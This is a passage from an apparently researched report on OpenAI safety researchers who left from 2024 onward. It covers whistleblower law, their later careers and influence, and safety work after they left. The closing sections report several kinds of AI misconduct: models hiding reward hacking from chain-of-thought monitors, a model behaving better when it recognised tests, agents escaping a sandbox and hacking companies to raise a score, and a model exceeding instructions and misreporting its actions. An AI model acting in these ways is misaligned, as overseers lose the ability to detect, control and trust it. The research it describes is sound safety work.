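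California partly filled the gap in 2025 with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that protects employees only when they report a catastrophic danger. The law defines this as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had also narrowed the group of people the law covers.

The main proposal in Congress is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to LawAI, the row over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped persuade lawmakers that they needed such a bill, and Grassley's office cited the chilling effect of AI companies' severance agreements as a reason for it. The bill would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to employees of AI companies. A worker who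 suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay.

In June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate committee that had received it the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Two members of the House also published a draft Great American AI Act with its own whistleblower section, but they had not introduced it when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) appeared.

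Attempts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in September, when Republican senators blocked efforts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The defence bill remained the best chance for passing them. On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to change other parts of that bill (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

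Even if Congress passes the amendment, it may not solve the problem that OpenAI's leavers faced. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bills, point out that the bills make a silencing agreement unenforceable only once a whistleblower has come forward. A person still deciding whether to speak would have to trust that a judge would rule in their favor. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage people from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know that. The bills also do not make clear that taking back equity counts as retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues think one extra sentence would make this clear.

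Retaliation would also remain difficult to prove, since a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI did so in October 2026, when three safety researchers disputed their dismissals.

The federal bill protects warnings to bodies such as Congress and the Justice Department, or to the employee's own managers. Kokotajlo told the public that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, which was a judgement about the company's character, not a report of a specific danger. Former employees who want to criticise an AI company in public, as he did, still depend mainly on what the company put in their contract.

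### How to read the silence

A leaver's silence about safety before 22 May 2024 is very weak evidence of what they thought. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the people who leave a company do so over safety, and that under an agreement like OpenAI's only 15% of them are willing to risk their equity by saying so. A leaver who stays silent then still has a 46% chance of having left over safety, only slightly below the initial 50%. If the company lifts the agreement and 60% of those who left over safety speak, the chance for someone who remains silent falls to 29%, so their silence is stronger evidence that they left for another reason.

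The timing of some statements fits the idea that the agreements kept leavers quiet. Saunders would not comment in May, signed the open letter in June, and was giving interviews by July. Gretchen Krueger resigned on 14 May and made it public on 22 May, the day OpenAI announced it was releasing former staff from the restrictions. Neither sequence proves that the agreements were the reason, and Krueger may have needed a week to decide what to say. Leike is a counterexample, because he criticised OpenAI before it released anyone. Either he had not signed, or he was prepared to break the agreement.

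The agreement also distorted the record by blocking criticism while allowing praise. Any non-disparagement clause would have allowed Ilya Sutskever's warm farewell of 14 May, but a bitter one could have cost him a fortune. This is another reason to give his praise little weight, though his terms are not publicly known.

The people who spoke out in the spring of 2024 were unusually determined or could afford to lose the money, so they were not a random sample of those who left. Kokotajlo told the forum that his family was doing fine without it. A colleague who shared his opinions but had debts or a sick parent to support might well have signed the agreement and said nothing publicly.

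Some of those who left quietly may have had no criticism to make. Since the release, the public record may even overrepresent critics, because people with a grievance have a reason to write an open letter and people who left contentedly usually don't. The researchers who left after 22 May without giving a reason should also have received paperwork without the clause, so their silence is somewhat better evidence that they had no complaint than silence in April was. They still had reasons to hold back criticism, though, because many held shares that they could sell only when OpenAI arranged a sale, and most would want to keep working in a small industry where a future employer might remember what they had said about the last one.

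## Where did the leavers go, and what did they achieve outside?

Jan Leike's last day at OpenAI was 16 May 2024. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, where he was still trying to make AI safer from inside a company that builds it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI a month before Leike, abandoned that strategy. He later set up a nonprofit and has tried to influence the industry from outside.

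The table sorts 11 of the 21 people who left in 2024 by what they did next.

| Destination | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| A rival AI company | 3 | Jan Leike, John Schulman and Todor Markov, all to Anthropic (Schulman later moved to Mira Murati's start-up) |
| A new AI company | 1 | Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence |
| Investment | 1 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of a hedge fund |
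| Research or public advocacy | 6 | Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, William Saunders |

The last row includes anyone who left for research outside the industry or has signed at least two public appeals about AI companies. The table omits ten people, including six of the seven researchers who had left by late August 2024, so the proportions mean little. It probably undercounts those at Anthropic. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "some of these former employees" worked at Anthropic, but the table places only one of the 12, Markov, there.

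### Moving the strategy to another company

Leike and Schulman both took safety research jobs at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Schulman had said before he left that AGI might be possible in two or three years. Someone who believes that has little time to wait for new laws or build an institution from nothing, and will want to work straight away on the most advanced models, which only a few companies have.

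One objection to moving to Anthropic is that it faces the same commercial pressure as OpenAI. Saunders told the Senate that "the incentives to prioritize rapid development apply to the entire industry". KTVU reported that by May 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Public shareholders would give Anthropic's managers another reason to worry about falling behind. A researcher who changes companies also strengthens the new employer's research, which may lead rivals to work faster.

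Companies under the same pressure can still behave differently, though. Kokotajlo and Saunders gave an example in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which defended a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. Anthropic had raised specific concerns and asked for changes, then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Kokotajlo and Saunders disagreed with some of those changes but thought Anthropic had engaged honestly. The difference in conduct is real, but this was one dispute from 2024, and supporting a bill costs a company less than delaying a profitable model.

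Joining Anthropic was a reasonable bet for someone who thought OpenAI's leaders were the problem, but it made less sense for anyone who shared Saunders's view that the problem was the incentives. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities and his team's lack of computing power, problems that different management could fix. Schulman denied that a lack of support had driven him out, and he stayed at Anthropic for only about five months, so his move is weak evidence for either view.

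### Sutskever's company without products

On 19 June 2024, five weeks after he resigned, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence, a company he had founded with Daniel Gross, the former head of Apple's AI work, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Its only aim is to develop superintelligence safely. The company says it has no product cycles to distract its staff and that its structure protects the work from short-term commercial pressure.

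Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, sells nothing, which directly addresses Leike's complaint that safety at OpenAI had come second to "shiny products". It has no launch dates to meet, and Sutskever no longer has to ask another executive for computing power.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, still has to raise money. Investors put in $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. Six months later they valued it at $30 billion, or about $1.5 billion for each of its roughly 20 employees, although it had no revenue. Meta tried to buy the company in the first half of 2025. Sutskever refused, but the chief executive, Daniel Gross, left to join Meta, and Sutskever took over his role. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to help expand the company's computing power about tenfold and planned to invest $5 billion.

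Investors who pay those prices expect a return eventually, and superintelligence is the only thing the company plans to make. The arrangement may therefore only postpone commercial pressure, which could return when the company has built something very powerful and its investors want to sell it while the researchers want more time to test it. Sutskever might resist, since he has already turned down one large buyer, but relying on one person's judgement is an obvious weakness in a safety plan. His company also adds another competitor to a race that Adler thought was already moving dangerously fast.

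### Aschenbrenner's fund

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI systems will be able to conduct their own AI research by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of them could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in less than a year. He also warned that China and Russia might exploit the technology.

He then founded a hedge fund with the same name. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the investor Nat Friedman, and Gross, who had co-founded Sutskever's company. The fund managed about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026. It lost about $35 billion that same month, because shares in AI infrastructure fell sharply and it had invested with borrowed money. It had to sell all its publicly traded shares but kept some private investments.

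The losses don't show that the essay was wrong, because an investor who borrows heavily can be right about the next ten years and still run out of money in a bad month. But the fund is hard to count as a continuation of safety work, because it makes money when companies build more AI infrastructure, which gives its founder a financial reason to want them to build it quickly. Brundage thought people were right to be suspicious of policy advice from anyone with money in the industry, and that suspicion applies to a fund manager at least as much as to an employee with shares.

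### Working from outside

O'Keefe went to the Institute for Law & AI, and Brundage left to work on AI policy independently. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a small research group in Berkeley, California, that studies how AI might develop and affect society.

These three did give up working from inside, at least for themselves. They can speak freely but no longer see unreleased models or attend the meetings where managers decide what to release. Their knowledge of the company also goes out of date. Kokotajlo left before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so by late 2026 his first-hand knowledge was more than two and a half years old.

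The leavers' clearest achievement came early, when OpenAI dropped its lifelong ban on criticism within days of the press exposing it and soon after Kokotajlo had refused to sign. The cause is easy to see because the company had used the agreements for years and changed them only once they became a scandal. The leavers' contribution to later events is much harder to work out, because they were usually asking for things that many other people wanted too.

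### The California letter

On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill, SB 1047. Kokotajlo and Saunders answered the next day in a letter to the governor and the leaders of the legislature.

The bill would have required developers of the largest models to safeguard against catastrophic harm and publish their safety plans. It would also have protected employees who warned the state's attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that misled the public could have faced consequences if the deception led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

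Kokotajlo and Saunders argued that OpenAI had little to fear from the bill. The company had already accepted most of the requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, so the bill would mainly force it to show that it was keeping those commitments. They dismissed the warning that AI developers would leave California, because OpenAI had said something similar about Europe's AI Act and had not left Europe. They also thought Congress would not act in time. They pointed out that Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI but now opposed regulation when "actual regulation is on the table".

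The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill determined which models to regulate based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without taking into account whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

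Newsom agreed with the leavers on two points. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. But he rejected the bill mainly because he objected to using size as the test. Kokotajlo and Saunders had written to rebut OpenAI and had not discussed that question.

There is no good reason to think their letter affected the result. California passed SB 53 in 2025, but by then many people had argued for a law on advanced AI, and nobody can say how much two former employees contributed.

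The letter also made little use of what its writers had learned at OpenAI. For the incidents it describes, such as the early release of GPT-4 in India and the security breach, it links to press reports that any outsider could have found. Confidentiality probably explains this. Kokotajlo and Saunders could still add their own experience of the exit agreements and their judgement, as former employees, that OpenAI's voluntary promises were not enough. That judgement matters to whether a state needs a law, but legislators had to take it largely on trust.

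### Saunders before the Senate

Saunders said more from his own knowledge when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists the other witnesses as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google; and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser.

Saunders thought a company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. He cited o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. As a teenager he had spent years training for an international computer science competition. OpenAI's models had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal, and had overtaken him in an area close to his own job. He also warned that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

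OpenAI announced o1 about seven months after Saunders left, so he knew about it only as an outsider. But he also described security gaps that had existed while he worked there, and said the Superalignment team had been working out how to control future AI systems "as we went along", a prospect he found terrifying given the possible harm. He said the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Anonymous sources had made the same complaint to Kahn in May, and Saunders, a former manager on the team, put it on the Senate's record under his own name.

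He asked the senators for three main things. He wanted employees to have a clear point of contact in government, with legal protection when they used it. He wanted outside experts to test models before and after release, and companies to share the results. And he wanted an independent body to oversee the industry, along the lines of a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed.

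Only the request for legal protection has led to a bill that closely matches it. Hawley, the senior Republican at the hearing, was among the U.S. senators who introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, not the one that had heard Saunders, and it was still not law in November 2026.

The leavers probably helped bring about the bill, but more through the earlier dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork than through anything Saunders told the subcommittee. Hawley was involved in both the hearing and the bill, but the framework shows that he wanted to regulate AI before he heard Saunders.

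### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future that did not call for passing a law or stopping a merger. In the scenario, AI systems automate more and more software development, then AI research itself, which speeds up the development of the next systems. By around the end of 2027, AI agents that need no supervision are better than people at everything. The scenario also covers the effects on the economy, US politics and international relations.

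The scenario attracted far more attention than most forecasts by small nonprofits, partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI, he had written a similar piece called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose judged that a number of its predictions had "proved prescient". Kokotajlo evidently did not need inside knowledge to forecast well, though his time at the company may have improved his understanding of how an AI lab works. His very public resignation surely also helped draw attention to the scenario.

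In November 2025 Kokotajlo clarified that his median estimate for AGI had moved to the 2030s, later than the date in the title of AI 2027. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that he had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. His median is the date by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, so he could still consider 2027 a serious possibility. Neither date has come yet, so it is too early to judge whether the forecast was right.

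Any story this detailed is also unlikely to come true in full, even if each part is reasonable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a bare probability, although every added detail makes it less likely. A concrete story is still useful because critics can say exactly which step they doubt. It is reasonable to credit *AI 2027* with a good deal of that argument, though no law or company decision can so far be traced to it.

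### The employees' brief

In the same month, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to submit an amicus brief, which offers a judge information or arguments from people who are not parties to a case, in Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request on 11 April. The former employees argued that OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control would betray the mission that had attracted them to the company.

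The most valuable part of what the former employees said is their account of how OpenAI recruited people, because only employees could give it. Some staff had turned down Google and Anthropic because a nonprofit oversaw OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. If so, OpenAI gained skilled researchers by promising oversight that it later tried to remove.

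Markov went further in a three-page declaration, saying he had come to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted and kept idealistic people but did nothing to restrain the company's growth.

Markov worked for Anthropic by then, so OpenAI could easily dismiss him as biased. But his testimony went against his financial interest, because he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. The harder problem is that "smoke screen" implies intent. OpenAI's leaders may have believed in the Charter in 2018 and found it inconvenient later, and a researcher who felt deceived in 2025 could not easily tell that from deliberate deception.

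The judge refused to accept the brief, saying that it contained factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions she had to settle at that stage.

### Who kept the nonprofit in control?

Less than a month after Lessig filed the brief, OpenAI changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The order of events gives a rough idea of how much the former employees influenced that decision.

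| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, begins to review the restructuring |
| About 9 April 2025 | California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups ask the state's attorney general to halt it |
| 11 April 2025 | Twelve former employees ask to file their brief |
| 23 April 2025 | More than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI employees, appeal to both attorneys general |
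| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control |
| 27–28 October 2025 | California and Delaware settle their conditions and let the restructuring proceed |

The 23 April appeal to the attorneys general was better directed than the brief, because OpenAI could not restructure without them, whereas the judge could only decide the case in front of her. The signatories, who included Adler, Kokotajlo and Krueger along with Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, demand more information and make sure the nonprofit kept control.

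OpenAI also had to finish the restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment round, according to Goldman (2025) in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Every month of delay therefore strengthened the two officials' position.

The people who made the decisions did not credit the former employees' petition for the reversal. OpenAI (2025) said it had changed course after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) credited Jennings and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentioned the petition in its report on the reversal, so a reader might still easily conclude that one had led to the other.

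Both accounts are self-serving, since officials like to take credit and a company would rather give in to regulators than to its critics. The phrase "civic leaders" could include the people who signed the letter. But Jennings had started her review six months before any of the spring appeals, and 12 days is little time to redesign a company worth $300 billion. OpenAI was probably already looking for a compromise when the letter arrived. The former employees may have made it harder for the attorneys general to accept a weak one, and their evidence about recruitment helped explain why the nonprofit's control mattered. They were one of several groups pressing for the same outcome, and the officials with the power to refuse had the most influence.

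The result was worth having. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the nonprofit would retain control of the new company. Under Delaware's conditions, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

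The conditions still leave a large gap. The nonprofit needs only two directors who do not also sit on the company's board, so the same people can make up most of both boards and supervise themselves. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 also had strong powers on paper, yet its decision was reversed within a week. The signatories had also asked the attorneys general to halt the restructuring, but OpenAI went ahead with it and removed the cap on investors' returns.

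### The verdict

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, including Rosie Campbell's account of why she left, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

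The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue when he filed in 2024. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2026). The judge dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely". OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported plans for a for-profit business, and objected only once OpenAI had become a serious competitor to his own AI company.

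The verdict therefore does not show whether the former employees were right about the mission. They had made a complaint similar to Musk's but had no claim of their own in the case. An appeal might settle the question, but Musk would first have to overturn the ruling on timing, which the judge suggested would be difficult.

OpenAI later used the terms that the attorneys general had obtained in its defense in court. Sarah Eddy, one of its lawyers, told the jury in her closing argument that the nonprofit still controlled the business and that two state attorneys general oversaw it, according to KTVU. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had been planning to end the nonprofit's control.

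## What became of safety work at OpenAI after they left?

Daniel Kokotajlo counted about 16 people who had worked on AGI safety and were still at OpenAI in August 2024. The company later hired more safety researchers and kept testing its models and publishing some of the results. In 2026, current and former staff had the same arguments as in 2024, but by then OpenAI's models had done real damage.

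### Who took over

OpenAI's safety leadership kept changing. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Lilian Weng had all left by the end of 2024. The Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, also changed heads. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led the team, to other work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the team day to day, and then Candela stepped down, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

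By September 2026 Saachi Jain was head of safety systems. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a second-hand account of a story in The Information, safety reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman. If that is right, Chen settles disputes over safety while also being responsible for making the models more capable. Research managers had the same conflict in 2024, when they refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. The arrangement has one advantage: Chen can act on a bad test result without first persuading another department.

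### A committee that can stop a release

The most important new body was the Safety and Security Committee. At first it could only advise the board. In September 2024 OpenAI made it independent of management and Altman left it, according to The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that it has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

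This is more formal power than any safety researcher at OpenAI had in 2024. But a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it, as OpenAI found in July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test. The committee oversees safety and security practices across the company, so it can also ask about testing and training. It is difficult for outsiders to judge how hard it presses on these questions. Сизов noted in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered a journalist's question about his view of them.

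On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano had co-developed the method of training models on people's ratings at OpenAI, left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

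He has been an outspoken director. In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, when she was a director, for co-writing a much milder paper.

### Why people stayed

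The reasons people stayed are harder to document than the reasons people left, because only people who leave write farewell posts. In 2024 some of those who stayed were also afraid to speak. Kokotajlo said that current employees had endorsed that June's open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, the NZ Herald reported.

The Superalignment team's weak-to-strong paper had 12 authors. By late August 2024 seven had left OpenAI and five were still there. At least three of the five, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar, remained in July 2026. Gao had been slow to sign the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Someone who had held out against nearly the whole company could evidently stay, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone with independent views left.

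Other researchers joined after the exits, almost certainly knowing what Leike and Kokotajlo had said. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang, an intern at OpenAI in 2019, returned in 2025 after leading a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. After OpenAI dismissed all three in 2026, they published an open letter that included a reason for having worked there: people who work on safety inside the company "see risks before anyone else" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Two years earlier, Peter Salib had made the same argument for working at OpenAI.

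Christiano gave the fullest explanation of why someone who expects a catastrophe might go back to OpenAI, though his job is oversight rather than research. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that loss of control over AI was a real risk "in the very near term" and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to make the risk acceptable. He joined because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". He also asked people to judge every AI developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify and not to treat his appointment as an endorsement, which was sensible because a well-known safety researcher's name is useful to the company.

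### What the safety researchers found

Much of OpenAI's safety research after 2024 dealt with reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without writing code that worked. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as a monitor, caught 60% of cases when it could see only the other model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought.

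They then tried training the model not to think about cheating by penalising it whenever the monitor spotted such thoughts. This helped at first, but with enough training the model still cheated and no longer wrote about it, so the monitor could no longer detect it. Baker and his colleagues recommended leaving the chain of thought alone, even if the resulting model behaves a little worse, because developers need to read it.

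The experiment is close to what the Superalignment team had planned, because a weaker supervisor monitored a stronger model. Baker and Gao had worked on both projects.

In a second project, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train deception out of OpenAI's o3. The researchers, who included Balesni, then at Apollo, taught the model to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before it acted (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). On 26 evaluations that differed from its training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3 often recognised that it was being tested, and it behaved worse when it didn't recognise this. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 getting better at spotting tests, and nobody could tell how much.

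The same difficulty appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on a model the company released on 3 September 2026. Six days after publishing the report, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain which tests its researchers had built after training the model. It also warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and said readers should consider the limits of its monitoring and the evidence that the model could recognise tests. The warning is good, but the public had already been using the model for almost a week.

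Korbak and colleagues wrote that the chain of thought in the most advanced models was also becoming less useful for catching misbehaviour, and that Korbak had investigated why this had happened in the Astra models. They quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as calling chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

Serious safety research continued at OpenAI, and some of it was as good as anything the Superalignment team had published. This doesn't show that OpenAI gave its researchers the computing power it had promised in 2023, or that their work was keeping up with advances in the models.

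### The break-in and the statement on pacing

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

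Leike had asked for more work on security and monitoring when he resigned, and the break-in was a failure of both. Kokotajlo and Saunders had argued in August 2024 that OpenAI's mistakes had done little harm only because its systems were still limited. The break-in fits their argument well, though it was not a catastrophe either.

A week later, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the U.S. government to help build the tools for slowing down AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatures, 330 of them from OpenAI (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*). By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed, according to Korbak and colleagues.

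Pachocki, Chen and Jain all signed the open letter on the first day. The company also issued a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, saying that the world might one day need to "pace the rate of AI advancement" and that it hoped to help. An employee took little risk by signing something that the chief scientist had signed and the company supported. The signatures are therefore good evidence that concern about the speed of AI had spread well beyond the safety teams, but much weaker evidence that staff were willing to oppose their managers.

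The statement may still have been a success for the people who started it. Wang's letter with Korbak and Balesni credits her with naming the idea "pacing", and Altman was using the word within days. Persuading executives is one thing people hope to achieve by working inside a company.

### The pause and the shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models and introducing new safety practices because its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. The contrast was probably uncomfortable for people who had left OpenAI for Anthropic because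 of safety, although OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had greatly strengthened its protections against such misuse.

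Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported its actions truthfully (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jain told reporters that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

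The best evidence that safety staff still had influence in 2026 is that OpenAI gave up a product launch because its safety tests had gone badly. This is stronger evidence than support for a statement, which requires almost no sacrifice from a company. OpenAI had not admitted to a problem this serious in 2024.

Still, an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is also a bad product. Customers give these agents access to their email and code, so OpenAI's commercial managers had their own reasons to hold this one back. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which limited what it lost by holding the model back. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that worries only people thinking about the long term. I know of no public case in which OpenAI has given up a model like that.

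### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They responded with an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job. The letter describes an unprecedented investigation, during which OpenAI was still writing its internal policies.

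Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues wrote that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

In Wang's case, an executive had given her access to a mailbox for recruiting. She wrote that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it did not, and the executive's messages appeared among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

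All three denied leaking information to a news site about new kinds of model that would be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the leak had damaged their own work. They also complained of a rumour about a memo to the board, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave no further details. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

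The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the policies were clear. The letter denies that Korbak and Balesni broke the rules in force at the time, but not that they shared information with outsiders. If OpenAI was still writing those rules in the summer, it is hard to call them clear. But people can also use unsettled rules to justify sharing more than they should, and a company that had just suffered a leak had good reason to be strict. OpenAI's silence on the details is not an admission, since employers often say little about why they dismissed someone, partly for legal reasons.

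Wang's account would be the easiest to check, because the IT department should have records of her requests and of when she opened the message. If those records support her, dismissing her looks very harsh. The records would not settle the other two cases.

Signing "Pacing the Frontier", as Wang did, could not have been the reason anyone was dismissed, because hundreds of colleagues and several executives signed it too. The dismissals look more like Leopold Aschenbrenner's in 2024. He had also shared a document with outside researchers and thought this was normal, and OpenAI had also called it a leak. Safety researchers need to talk to outsiders more than most employees do, because much of the expertise is outside the company. Strict rules on sharing information therefore affect them more, even if nobody intends this.

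The three asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. They also asked it to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals, because Korbak and the others feared that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and people who don't know what is allowed will tend to say less than the rules permit.

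### Robinson's resignation

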